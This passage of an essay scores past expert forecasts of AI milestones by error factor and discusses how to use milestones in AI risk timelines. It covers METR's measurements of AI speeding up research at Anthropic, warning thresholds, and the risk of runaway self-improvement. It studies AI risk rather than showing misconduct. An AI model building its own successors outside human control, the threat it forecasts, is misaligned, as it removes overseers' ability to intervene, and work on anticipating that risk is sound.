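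| Theorems for top journals | AI researchers | 2016 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 | partly |
| Famous unsolved problem | AI researchers | 2024 | about 30 | under 2 | 0.06 | partly |
| Accident-avoiding car | Reddy | 1988 | 30 | 35 | 1.2 | partly |
| Driverless car | Brin | 2012 | 5 | 10.4 | 2.1 | partly |
| Driverless car | Urmson | 2015 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 1.8 | partly |
| Driverless car | Musk | 2015 | 2 | 7.2 | 3.6 | partly |
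| Driverless car | Ford | 2016 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 1.2 | partly |
| Driverless car | General Motors | 2017 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 | partly |
| A million driverless trips a day | Waymo | 2018 | 4.8 | 8.7 so far | 1.8 at least | not done |
| A million robotaxis | Musk | 2019 | 1.7 | 7.6 so far | 4.5 at least | not done |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | AI researchers | 2016 | 5.5 | 9.6 at least | 1.7 at least | not done |
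| Self-replicating factory | Reddy | 1988 | 30 | 38 so far | 1.3 at least | not done |

Sixteen forecasts underestimated the difficulty, 13 overestimated it, and six were near hits, defined as a factor from 0.8 to 1.2. The median factor is 1.2, which is slightly optimistic, and the middle half runs from 0.3 to 1.8. The median understates the typical error because it falls between two groups that were badly wrong in opposite directions. Regardless of direction, the typical forecast was off by a factor of about two.

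The sample is small and hand-picked. Eleven of the 35 forecasts are about chess and eight are about cars, and Reddy's four all come from one thirty-year horizon that he may not have meant as a forecast. Adding the 18 expired car forecasts on Brooks's list would roughly double the number of underestimates. A group's median also hides disagreement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

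Errors about what a solution would show were more one-sided, with people mostly expecting it to show more than it did. Protein structure prediction is the only clear case where the solution showed what people expected. Forecasts for it still got the date wrong, so understanding what a task involves does not guarantee knowing when someone will do it.

### Testing the count

| Forecasts included | Number | Overestimated difficulty | Near hits | Underestimated difficulty | Median factor |
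|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35 | 13 | 6 | 16 | 1.2 |
| Researchers only | 23 | 11 | 3 | 9 | 0.8 |
| Loosest criteria | 32 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 0.8 |
| Strictest criteria | 34 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Made before 2010 | 21 | 7 | 5 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Made since 2010 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.5 |
| Physical tasks | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1.8 |
| All other tasks | 25 | 13 | 4 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Forecast wait of ten years or less | 21 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 1.8 |
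| Forecast wait of more than ten years | 14 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Only forecasts already due | 28 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 1.3 |

"Researchers only" leaves out Hut, Levy, Edwards, Adams, the car executives and all company announcements, which changes the majority from underestimates to overestimates. Changing the criteria can also reverse the majority. If a single demonstration is enough for a driverless car, Brin's and Urmson's forecasts become overestimates, and the three made after the demonstration (Musk's in 2015, Ford's and General Motors') drop out. The strictest version leaves out the disputed milestone about journal theorems. Neither version changes how chess is counted.

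The last row excludes seven forecasts that aren't due yet or never will be: Hut's, Li's, Bar-Hillel's, AlQuraishi's ten-year one and the three that AI researchers made about mathematics. These could enter the table only if the achievement came sooner than forecast, which biases the full count toward underestimates. Without them, underestimates outnumber overestimates by 16 to six, and by nine to five among researchers alone. This is the fairest count of direction, but it leaves out most of the largest errors, such as a thirty-year forecast for something that took under two years.

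The same bias explains part of the contrast between short and long forecasts, and arithmetic explains some of the rest. The forecast wait is the denominator of the error factor, so a forecast that happens to be too long gets a low factor and one that happens to be too short gets a high one.

The record therefore doesn't show that insiders are generally too optimistic or too pessimistic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a "persistent pattern" in which researchers underestimate how quickly breakthroughs will come. It cites forecasting contests on language and mathematics benchmarks, in which forecasters expected too little progress and AI experts expected even less. The contests are good evidence about such benchmarks, but people forecasting driverless cars over roughly the same years expected too much progress.

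### Task, period and purpose

The type of task predicts the direction of the error better than when the forecast was made. Of the 14 forecasts made since 2010, the six that overestimated the difficulty are all about Go, proteins or mathematics, and the other eight are all about cars or laundry.

Salesmanship could explain some of this, because most of the car forecasts came from people with something to promote. Eight forecasts in the table came from people or companies promoting their own projects (Dostert, Brin, Urmson, Musk twice, Ford, General Motors and Waymo). Seven were too short, and Ford's was close only because another company succeeded. Bar-Hillel and AlQuraishi were warning colleagues against too much optimism, and all three of their forecasts were too long. Todd's finding that AI company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic fits this pattern.

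But purpose can't be the whole explanation. In the 2016 survey, the same pool of researchers, with no product to sell, gave dates for laundry that were too early and dates for mathematics that were decades too late. They answered in the same year and under the same definition of "feasible", so neither the period nor their motives can account for the difference. This is the cleanest comparison in the record, though it involves only a few tasks.

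The type of task mattered less before 2010. Most forecasts from that period were about board games, and these were wrong in both directions. Of the five forecasts made before 1973, all but Bar-Hillel's "never" had timelines that were far too short.

### Two earlier studies

The best-known study of AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), is about human-level AI, not particular tasks. It used 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 implied a date. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Of the 62 forecasts labelled "expert", 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that expertise improved the forecasts.

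They also found that only 12 of 55 forecasts put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death, which counts against the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala used apparently recorded how people had reached their forecasts, with "expert authority" as one possible answer, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Five people, including Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake because the data were public.

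Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the forecaster's occupation:

| Group | Human-level AI in 10–25 years | In more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general intelligence | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The numbers are small, but the two kinds of researcher disagreed by about five years at the optimistic end and by at least about sixty at the pessimistic end, according to AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*. That doesn't show which group was right. People who work on general intelligence may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought success was near.

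Even without the error, the study couldn't show how accurate insiders are about named challenges. Armstrong and Sotala measured whether forecasts of human-level AI resembled each other, and they couldn't compute error factors because it hadn't happened yet. Their review of research on expertise suggests that named challenges should be easier to forecast, because experts do best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Chess programmers saw new ratings every year, while people forecasting human-level AI had nothing comparable to learn from. If that's right, experts' error factors for chess and Go are probably smaller than they would be for human-level AI.

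AI Impacts' *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* points out that people who publish forecasts expect AI sooner than people who answer surveys. Many of the 35 forecasts are also public statements, so they may be more optimistic than what most insiders privately believed.

For his 2016 review, Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their sources. He placed the peak of over-optimism between 1956 and 1973, but found that people often exaggerate the early hype. For example, Herbert Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years comes from a passage about which jobs people would keep. I. J. Good was more clearly overoptimistic. In 1962 he guessed that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994.

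The early field was also more divided than its famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nobody had built such a machine by 2022, so the largest group was right. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that the median answer, 50 years, was longer than in most surveys since 2005, although the 1972 survey offered no options between 20 and 50.

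Muehlhauser's review can't provide error factors for named tasks either, because it describes the mood of the field. He also warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collection of individual forecasts, which overlaps with Armstrong and Sotala's data. Of the 65 he examined, 46 came from three groups: early AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The caution he found after 1973 was about human-level AI, and in 1989 Hsu still expected a computer to become chess champion within five years.

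### Explanations of the errors

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that researchers who call something decades away are estimating how long it would take with their current tools. He suggests that one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks about five years earlier. Coulom's forecast fits this argument, since he was judging Go by the search method he had invented. So does a 2014 remark by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group built the Go program Fuego, that ten years earlier he had thought a win over the best players "wouldn't happen in my lifetime" (IEEE Spectrum, *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*). AlQuraishi and Bar-Hillel also looked at the methods they knew and saw no way to succeed with them.

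But this explanation works only for overestimates. Someone judging by the tools of 1957 should have expected chess to take much longer than ten years. Underestimates are better explained by what a 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls the "first-step fallacy". People who commit it see a simple system work and assume that a useful one will follow by the same route. Dostert had a demonstration with 250 words, Simon and Newell had programs that played rudimentary chess, and the car companies had vehicles that could complete a course or a journey. In each case the remaining difficulty was the variety of situations that the demonstration left out. The fallacy fits Reddy's self-replicating factory poorly, since nobody had even a simple version.

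People may also not know what the leading project can do. Yudkowsky points out that progress depends on whoever knows the most, while most forecasters have only average knowledge. When the program Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap in 2012, he said he had "no idea that computer go had come this far", according to the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs*. Google recounts that AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in a private match in 2015, and the public didn't learn of it until the following January. AlQuraishi similarly had no access to DeepMind's internal work.

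Secrecy can explain why outsiders were surprised, but not why people inside the leading projects were. Hsu led the effort that eventually beat Kasparov, and his 1989 forecast was too short by a factor of 1.6. Urmson ran the project that became Waymo, and his forecast was too short by a factor of 1.8. Li expected captioning to take a lifetime, but her own group was among the first to solve it. Yudkowsky cites Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew two years later. That is an error factor of 0.04, although Wright is a hand-picked example.

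Believing that a task is AI-complete could also make a forecast too long, but only for someone who also thought human-level AI was far away. Bar-Hillel thought good translation needed a universal encyclopedia, and Karpathy suspected that understanding a photograph might need a body. The researchers of the 1950s thought chess contained the core of human intellect, but they expected to master it in ten years because they thought general intelligence was close too. This belief also doesn't explain the errors about proteins or about Go, where programmers expected a win to show little about general intelligence. It explains errors about meaning much better, including the one about Winograd schemas, for which there is no dated forecast to score.

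Armstrong and Sotala suggest another distinction, between "grind", which takes only work and money, and "insight", which takes a new idea. They thought people could forecast grind fairly well but not insight, and gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem whose solution nobody could date. They guessed from its age that it probably wouldn't be solved soon, and they were right, since Alpöge and Claude's proof came 14 years later, in November 2026. The worst recent misses in the table are also in mathematics, which fits the view that insight is harder to forecast. But self-driving cars seemed to need only grind by 2015, and most forecasts still underestimated the time required by about a factor of two or more. Armstrong and Sotala allow for this by requiring forecasters to show first that no new idea is needed, which the car companies never did.

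Neural networks, a general method that learns from large amounts of data or practice, proved nine of the 13 overestimates wrong. Those nine cover Go, photographs, proteins, translation and mathematics, and the other four are all about chess, where IBM won with a special-purpose machine. Methods also spread between fields. Captioning borrowed its design from translation, and AlphaFold 2 borrowed attention from language processing, so an expert who watched only one task could easily miss an advance coming from another.

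Driverless cars are an exception to this explanation, because they use neural networks too and still arrived late. A general method helps most where examples are plentiful and mistakes do little harm, and a car can't learn by crashing millions of times. The explanation also means that the nine overestimates mostly reflect a single surprise, the success of deep learning, so they are not nine independent pieces of evidence.

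## Using expert-named milestones in AI risk timelines

Milestones are still useful in an AI risk timeline despite errors this large, but a forecaster has to allow for the errors and decide what each milestone is for.

A milestone can be a step towards a dangerous ability. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI could replace an AI company's human researchers, because such a system could build its own successors.

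A milestone can also be evidence of how fast AI is progressing, even if the task is harmless. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that very fast progress might have meant AI completing eight-hour software tasks with a 50% success rate by August 2025. That hadn't happened, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

A milestone can also trigger action. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, uses a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's own progress as an early warning.

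A milestone that serves one purpose may be useless for another. AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad was good evidence of how fast AI was progressing, but it would be a poor trigger for emergency measures because the result itself harms nobody.

### Metaculus's "weakly general AI"

Metaculus has a long-running question on when "weakly general" AI will be publicly known. To count, a single system must do all of the following:

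- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner competition's silver prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play

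The Metaculus forecast for "weak AGI" once stood at 18 October 2025, according to the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*. In February 2026, after that date had passed, the business professor Ethan Mollick counted every milestone except the Atari game as done, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

Even that count was generous, because Mollick credited three different models with the three parts, although the question requires one system. He credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, but GPT-4, a later model, scored only 87.5% on WinoGrande. At least one forecaster had also expected a different part, the Turing test, to come last. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called it the hardest because it was the only part with an opponent.

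A forecast that combines several tasks depends on the slowest one. If each of four tasks has an 80% chance of being done by some date, and the chances are independent, the chance that all four are done by then is only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In this question, the slowest task was a video game that AI companies had little reason to work on. Three months before an AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, anyone using the question as a warning would still have been waiting.

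### Two wordings, decades apart

Surveys of human-level AI have the opposite problem, because their milestone covers everything. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are the years by which the combined answers gave even odds:

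| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for machines being able to do every occupation was 69 to 104 years later than the date for every task, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They note that only the task question told people to assume no major disruption to science. Before answering the occupation question, people also had to think about truck drivers and surgeons, and then about a job that machines would be among the last to take over.

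Forecasts also depend on the format of the answer. In 2023, people who named a year for the task milestone gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities for set years gave it a 50% chance within 34 years. Adamczewski merges the task and occupation answers and gets a median of 2073. He advises against quoting any single year, and suggests saying that the median expert thinks full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103.

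When assessing risk, the early end of the range matters more than the middle. The 2023 respondents gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2027, and a report that cites only the middle estimate, 2047, leaves this out.

A headline date can also be conditional. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as AI that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median year was 2050, assuming that this agreement comes before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall chance is therefore about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%), and it reaches 50% only in the late 2050s.

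One person's forecasts can move just as far. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's best-known member, moved from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2027 by December 2022. An expert's forecast is therefore of little use without the date it was made.

### Extending a trend

Forecasters can extend a trend instead of asking anyone how hard a task is. Extrapolation beat many of the experts on chess and Go but failed for Waymo's rides. The best-known trend in general AI is METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon has doubled every four months. Greenblatt measured a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025 and 210 days over the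 longer run.

The experts' forecast is years later than the trend implies. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030. The record in May was 3.1 hours, about 1.4 doublings short of eight. AI would reach eight hours in late October 2026 if the record doubled every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubled every 210 days. For the experts' date to be right, the doubling time would have to rise to about three years.

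But the trend can't show how long a time horizon would make AI dangerous. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used time horizons to forecast when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. They admit that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon AI would need to reach that point, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree about whether the doublings will speed up. If some finite horizon is enough, tripling it would add only about six months to the forecast, at four months per doubling.

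Trend lines are also open to meaning errors. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on actual work at Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Performance on long programming tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well models would do jobs that take judgement.

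### The November 2026 update

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine several trends in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

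One measurement did most to change their minds. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, run less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They then tried several methods:

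| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but they aren't independent, because the methods rely heavily on recent data from a single company. Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Of the group's earlier forecasts, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and the August model predicted slower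 progress.

If METR is right, the researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but not on this assessment.) Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments, and experiments need computing power. In a simple model where the two matter equally,

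research progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling progress therefore takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

AI has not yet fully automated AI research. METR (2026) judged in September that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable answers but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this assessment as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still hold it back.

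### The procedure

These cases and the error factors suggest the following procedure.

1. **Choose a milestone tied to the harm.** Start from the harm and ask what AI would have to be able to do to cause it. The superhuman AI researcher is a good milestone for runaway self-improvement. *Montezuma's Revenge* isn't a good milestone for any harm.
2. **Write the criterion.** State the test, who will judge it, and whether the task has to be feasible, demonstrated or in wide use. In the essay that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes, "powerful AI" can prove unsolved theorems and write "extremely good novels". Mathematicians can rule on the theorems, but critics will never agree about the novels.
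3. **Widen the expert date by past error factors.** Use errors on similar tasks if there are enough of them, and the whole record if there aren't.
4. **Discount for meaning error.** Estimate how likely the dangerous ability is if AI reaches the milestone, and also how likely it is if AI doesn't.
5. **Set in advance what each outcome would change.** Write down the new probability and the action that follows, both for success and for a long wait. If neither outcome would change anything, the milestone isn't worth tracking.

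### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose experts give a median of 10 years until an AI carries out a month-long research project unaided, and 80% of such forecasts are wrong by no more than a factor of four in either direction. The 80% range then runs from 2.5 years (10 ÷ 4) to 40 years (10 × 4).

To get a probability for any particular date, assume that the wait follows a lognormal distribution. This means that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, which gives

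standard deviation = ln 4 ÷ 1.28 = 1.08

chance within 5 years = Φ(ln(5 ÷ 10) ÷ 1.08) = Φ(−0.64) = 26%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given number.

The combined table of 35 forecasts has a similar spread. The middle 80% of its error factors run from about 0.2 to 3.8, which is a 19-fold range, or a factor of about 4.4 (the square root of 19) either way.

| Assumption | Median | 80% range | Chance within 5 years |
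|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 4 either way | 10 years | 2.5–40 years | 26% |
| Spread of the combined table | 10 years | 2.3–44 years | 27% |
| The same spread, median halved | 5 years | 1.1–22 years | 50% |

The estimate therefore depends heavily on the median and hardly at all on the spread. Whether to halve the median depends on the task. Of the 25 past forecasts about non-physical tasks, 12 (48%) had an error factor of 0.5 or less, which is close to the figure in the last row. None of the ten forecasts about physical tasks had an error factor that low, so even 26% is probably too high for a robotics milestone. For software, 50% may also be too high, since nine of those 12 forecasts reflect a single surprise, deep learning.

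Next comes the discount for meaning error. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the dangerous ability arrives within the five years if AI reaches the milestone in that time, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of the dangerous ability is then

0.26 × 0.50 + 0.74 × 0.05 = 17%

With the median halved, it is about 28%. The second term is there because AI could become dangerous without ever passing this particular test.

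These inputs also imply that a forecaster should raise the 17% to at least 50% if AI reached the milestone tomorrow. A forecaster who already knows they would dismiss that success as weak evidence should lower the 50% now.

A long wait should change the forecast less than people might expect. Under the factor-of-four assumption, if five years pass without the milestone, the median is still about nine years away, and the chance of success in the next five years has risen from 26% to 32%. A careful forecaster could therefore say "about ten years" and give the same answer five years later, so experts who repeat the same wait in successive surveys aren't necessarily being careless.

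### Can a milestone be an alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no milestone will ever work as a trigger that everyone accepts. He starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three didn't react to the smoke or report it. Students on their own responded 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time.

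Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than doubtful that there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, but it makes it socially safe to leave because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else does.

He gives several reasons why an AI milestone can't do the same:

- The first impressive tasks that machines master are usually the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Each success can therefore mean that the task was easy, as many people concluded about chess.
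- An invention can look impossible even to the person about to make it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one.
- Nobody has watched a thousand civilisations develop AI, so nobody knows how many years usually separate a win at Go from human-level AI.

He concludes that every sign short of human-level AI itself will be open to dispute, and that anyone waiting for an agreed signal will wait too long.

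One objection is that people can agree on an alarm in advance. Anthropic's threshold is the best test of this so far. Cotra describes it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as the plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had greatly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put its central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra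 thinks it already has.

This mostly supports Yudkowsky. The company wrote a numerical threshold itself, and people still disagreed about whether the company had crossed it. But a dispute over 1.97 versus 2 is far narrower than one over whether AI is dangerous at all, and much of the dispute was avoidable. It arose because the company decided for itself whether it had crossed the threshold, and outsiders couldn't see most of the evidence. An independent judge with full access would help, as would a threshold set well below the dangerous level, so that small disagreements don't matter.

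Arguably, an alarm also doesn't have to convince everyone. A company or a government can act on disputed evidence, and evidence does change minds. The survey's forecast date for machines doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the AI Futures Project changed its forecast within days of METR's assessment. Still, informed people disagree widely. In 2026, some forecasters expected AI to surpass top experts as early as 2027, while the median expert on the institute's panel put a similar milestone in 2050.

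Yudkowsky's historical examples are weaker evidence. He hand-picked both Fermi and Wilbur Wright, and the makers of driverless cars felt that success was close when it was many years away. He accepts that people who say "fifty years" are sometimes right, but argues that an invention feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two. The wide spread of past errors fits that claim well.

### Capability or deployment?

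Some people think capability milestones matter less than deployment, because AI can't affect the world much until people use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it is widely used and when it affects society. American factories became more productive only two to four decades after they began adopting electricity, and driverless cars took more than ten years to go from a first demonstration to ten cities. But software can spread much faster, as ChatGPT did when it gained 100 million users within two months.

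The deployment view is right about harms that require many users, such as widespread job losses. Governments can watch those build up and adjust as they go. It is wrong about harms that require only one user, such as a cyberattack, or no users outside the company that built the model. For example, a company can use AI to speed up its own research without the public knowing that the model exists. This is why RAND would base safety measures on capabilities, and labour policy on what happens in the job market.

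AI can speed up research inside AI companies while its deployment elsewhere is slow. In November 2026, the best public models weren't good enough to replace an employee at Epoch AI, which suggests slow deployment in ordinary offices. That same month, METR reported that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic.

### Preparing for a short warning

A trigger is useful only if people can detect that AI has reached it, agree that it has, and respond before the harm occurs. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the superhuman AI researcher could arrive three to twenty months after that, so another 16-week delay could use up most or all of the warning time.

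Measures that take years, such as passing laws, training inspectors and protecting models from theft, therefore have to start before any trigger. Triggers should be reserved for actions that take days or weeks, such as stopping a training run or restricting access to a model, and someone must already have the authority to order them. RAND suggests concrete triggers, including AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or that substantially automates more than half of AI research. It also warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if progress is fast.

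Yudkowsky suggests that anyone who wants to wait should write down what they would do and how long before human-level AI they would start. The worked example can show how much waiting raises the risk of being too late. With a median of 10 years and errors of up to a factor of four, a safety measure that takes three years to set up has a 13% chance of being too late for the milestone if work starts today, and a 26% chance if work starts in two years. With the median halved and the wider spread, the chances are 33% and 50%.

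Many decisions can be made without settling the date. If the chance of the dangerous ability within five years is 17%, a measure that would fully prevent the harm is worth taking when the harm would cost more than about six times as much as the measure. At 28%, the ratio is a little under four. A catastrophe would cost far more than six times as much as training inspectors or securing a data centre, so those precautions are worth taking under either forecast. The date matters much more for expensive measures, such as the industry-wide pause or substantial slowdown that Lifland and colleagues call for. The case for starting one now is far stronger if AI can replace AI researchers in 2027 than if it can't do so until 2050.
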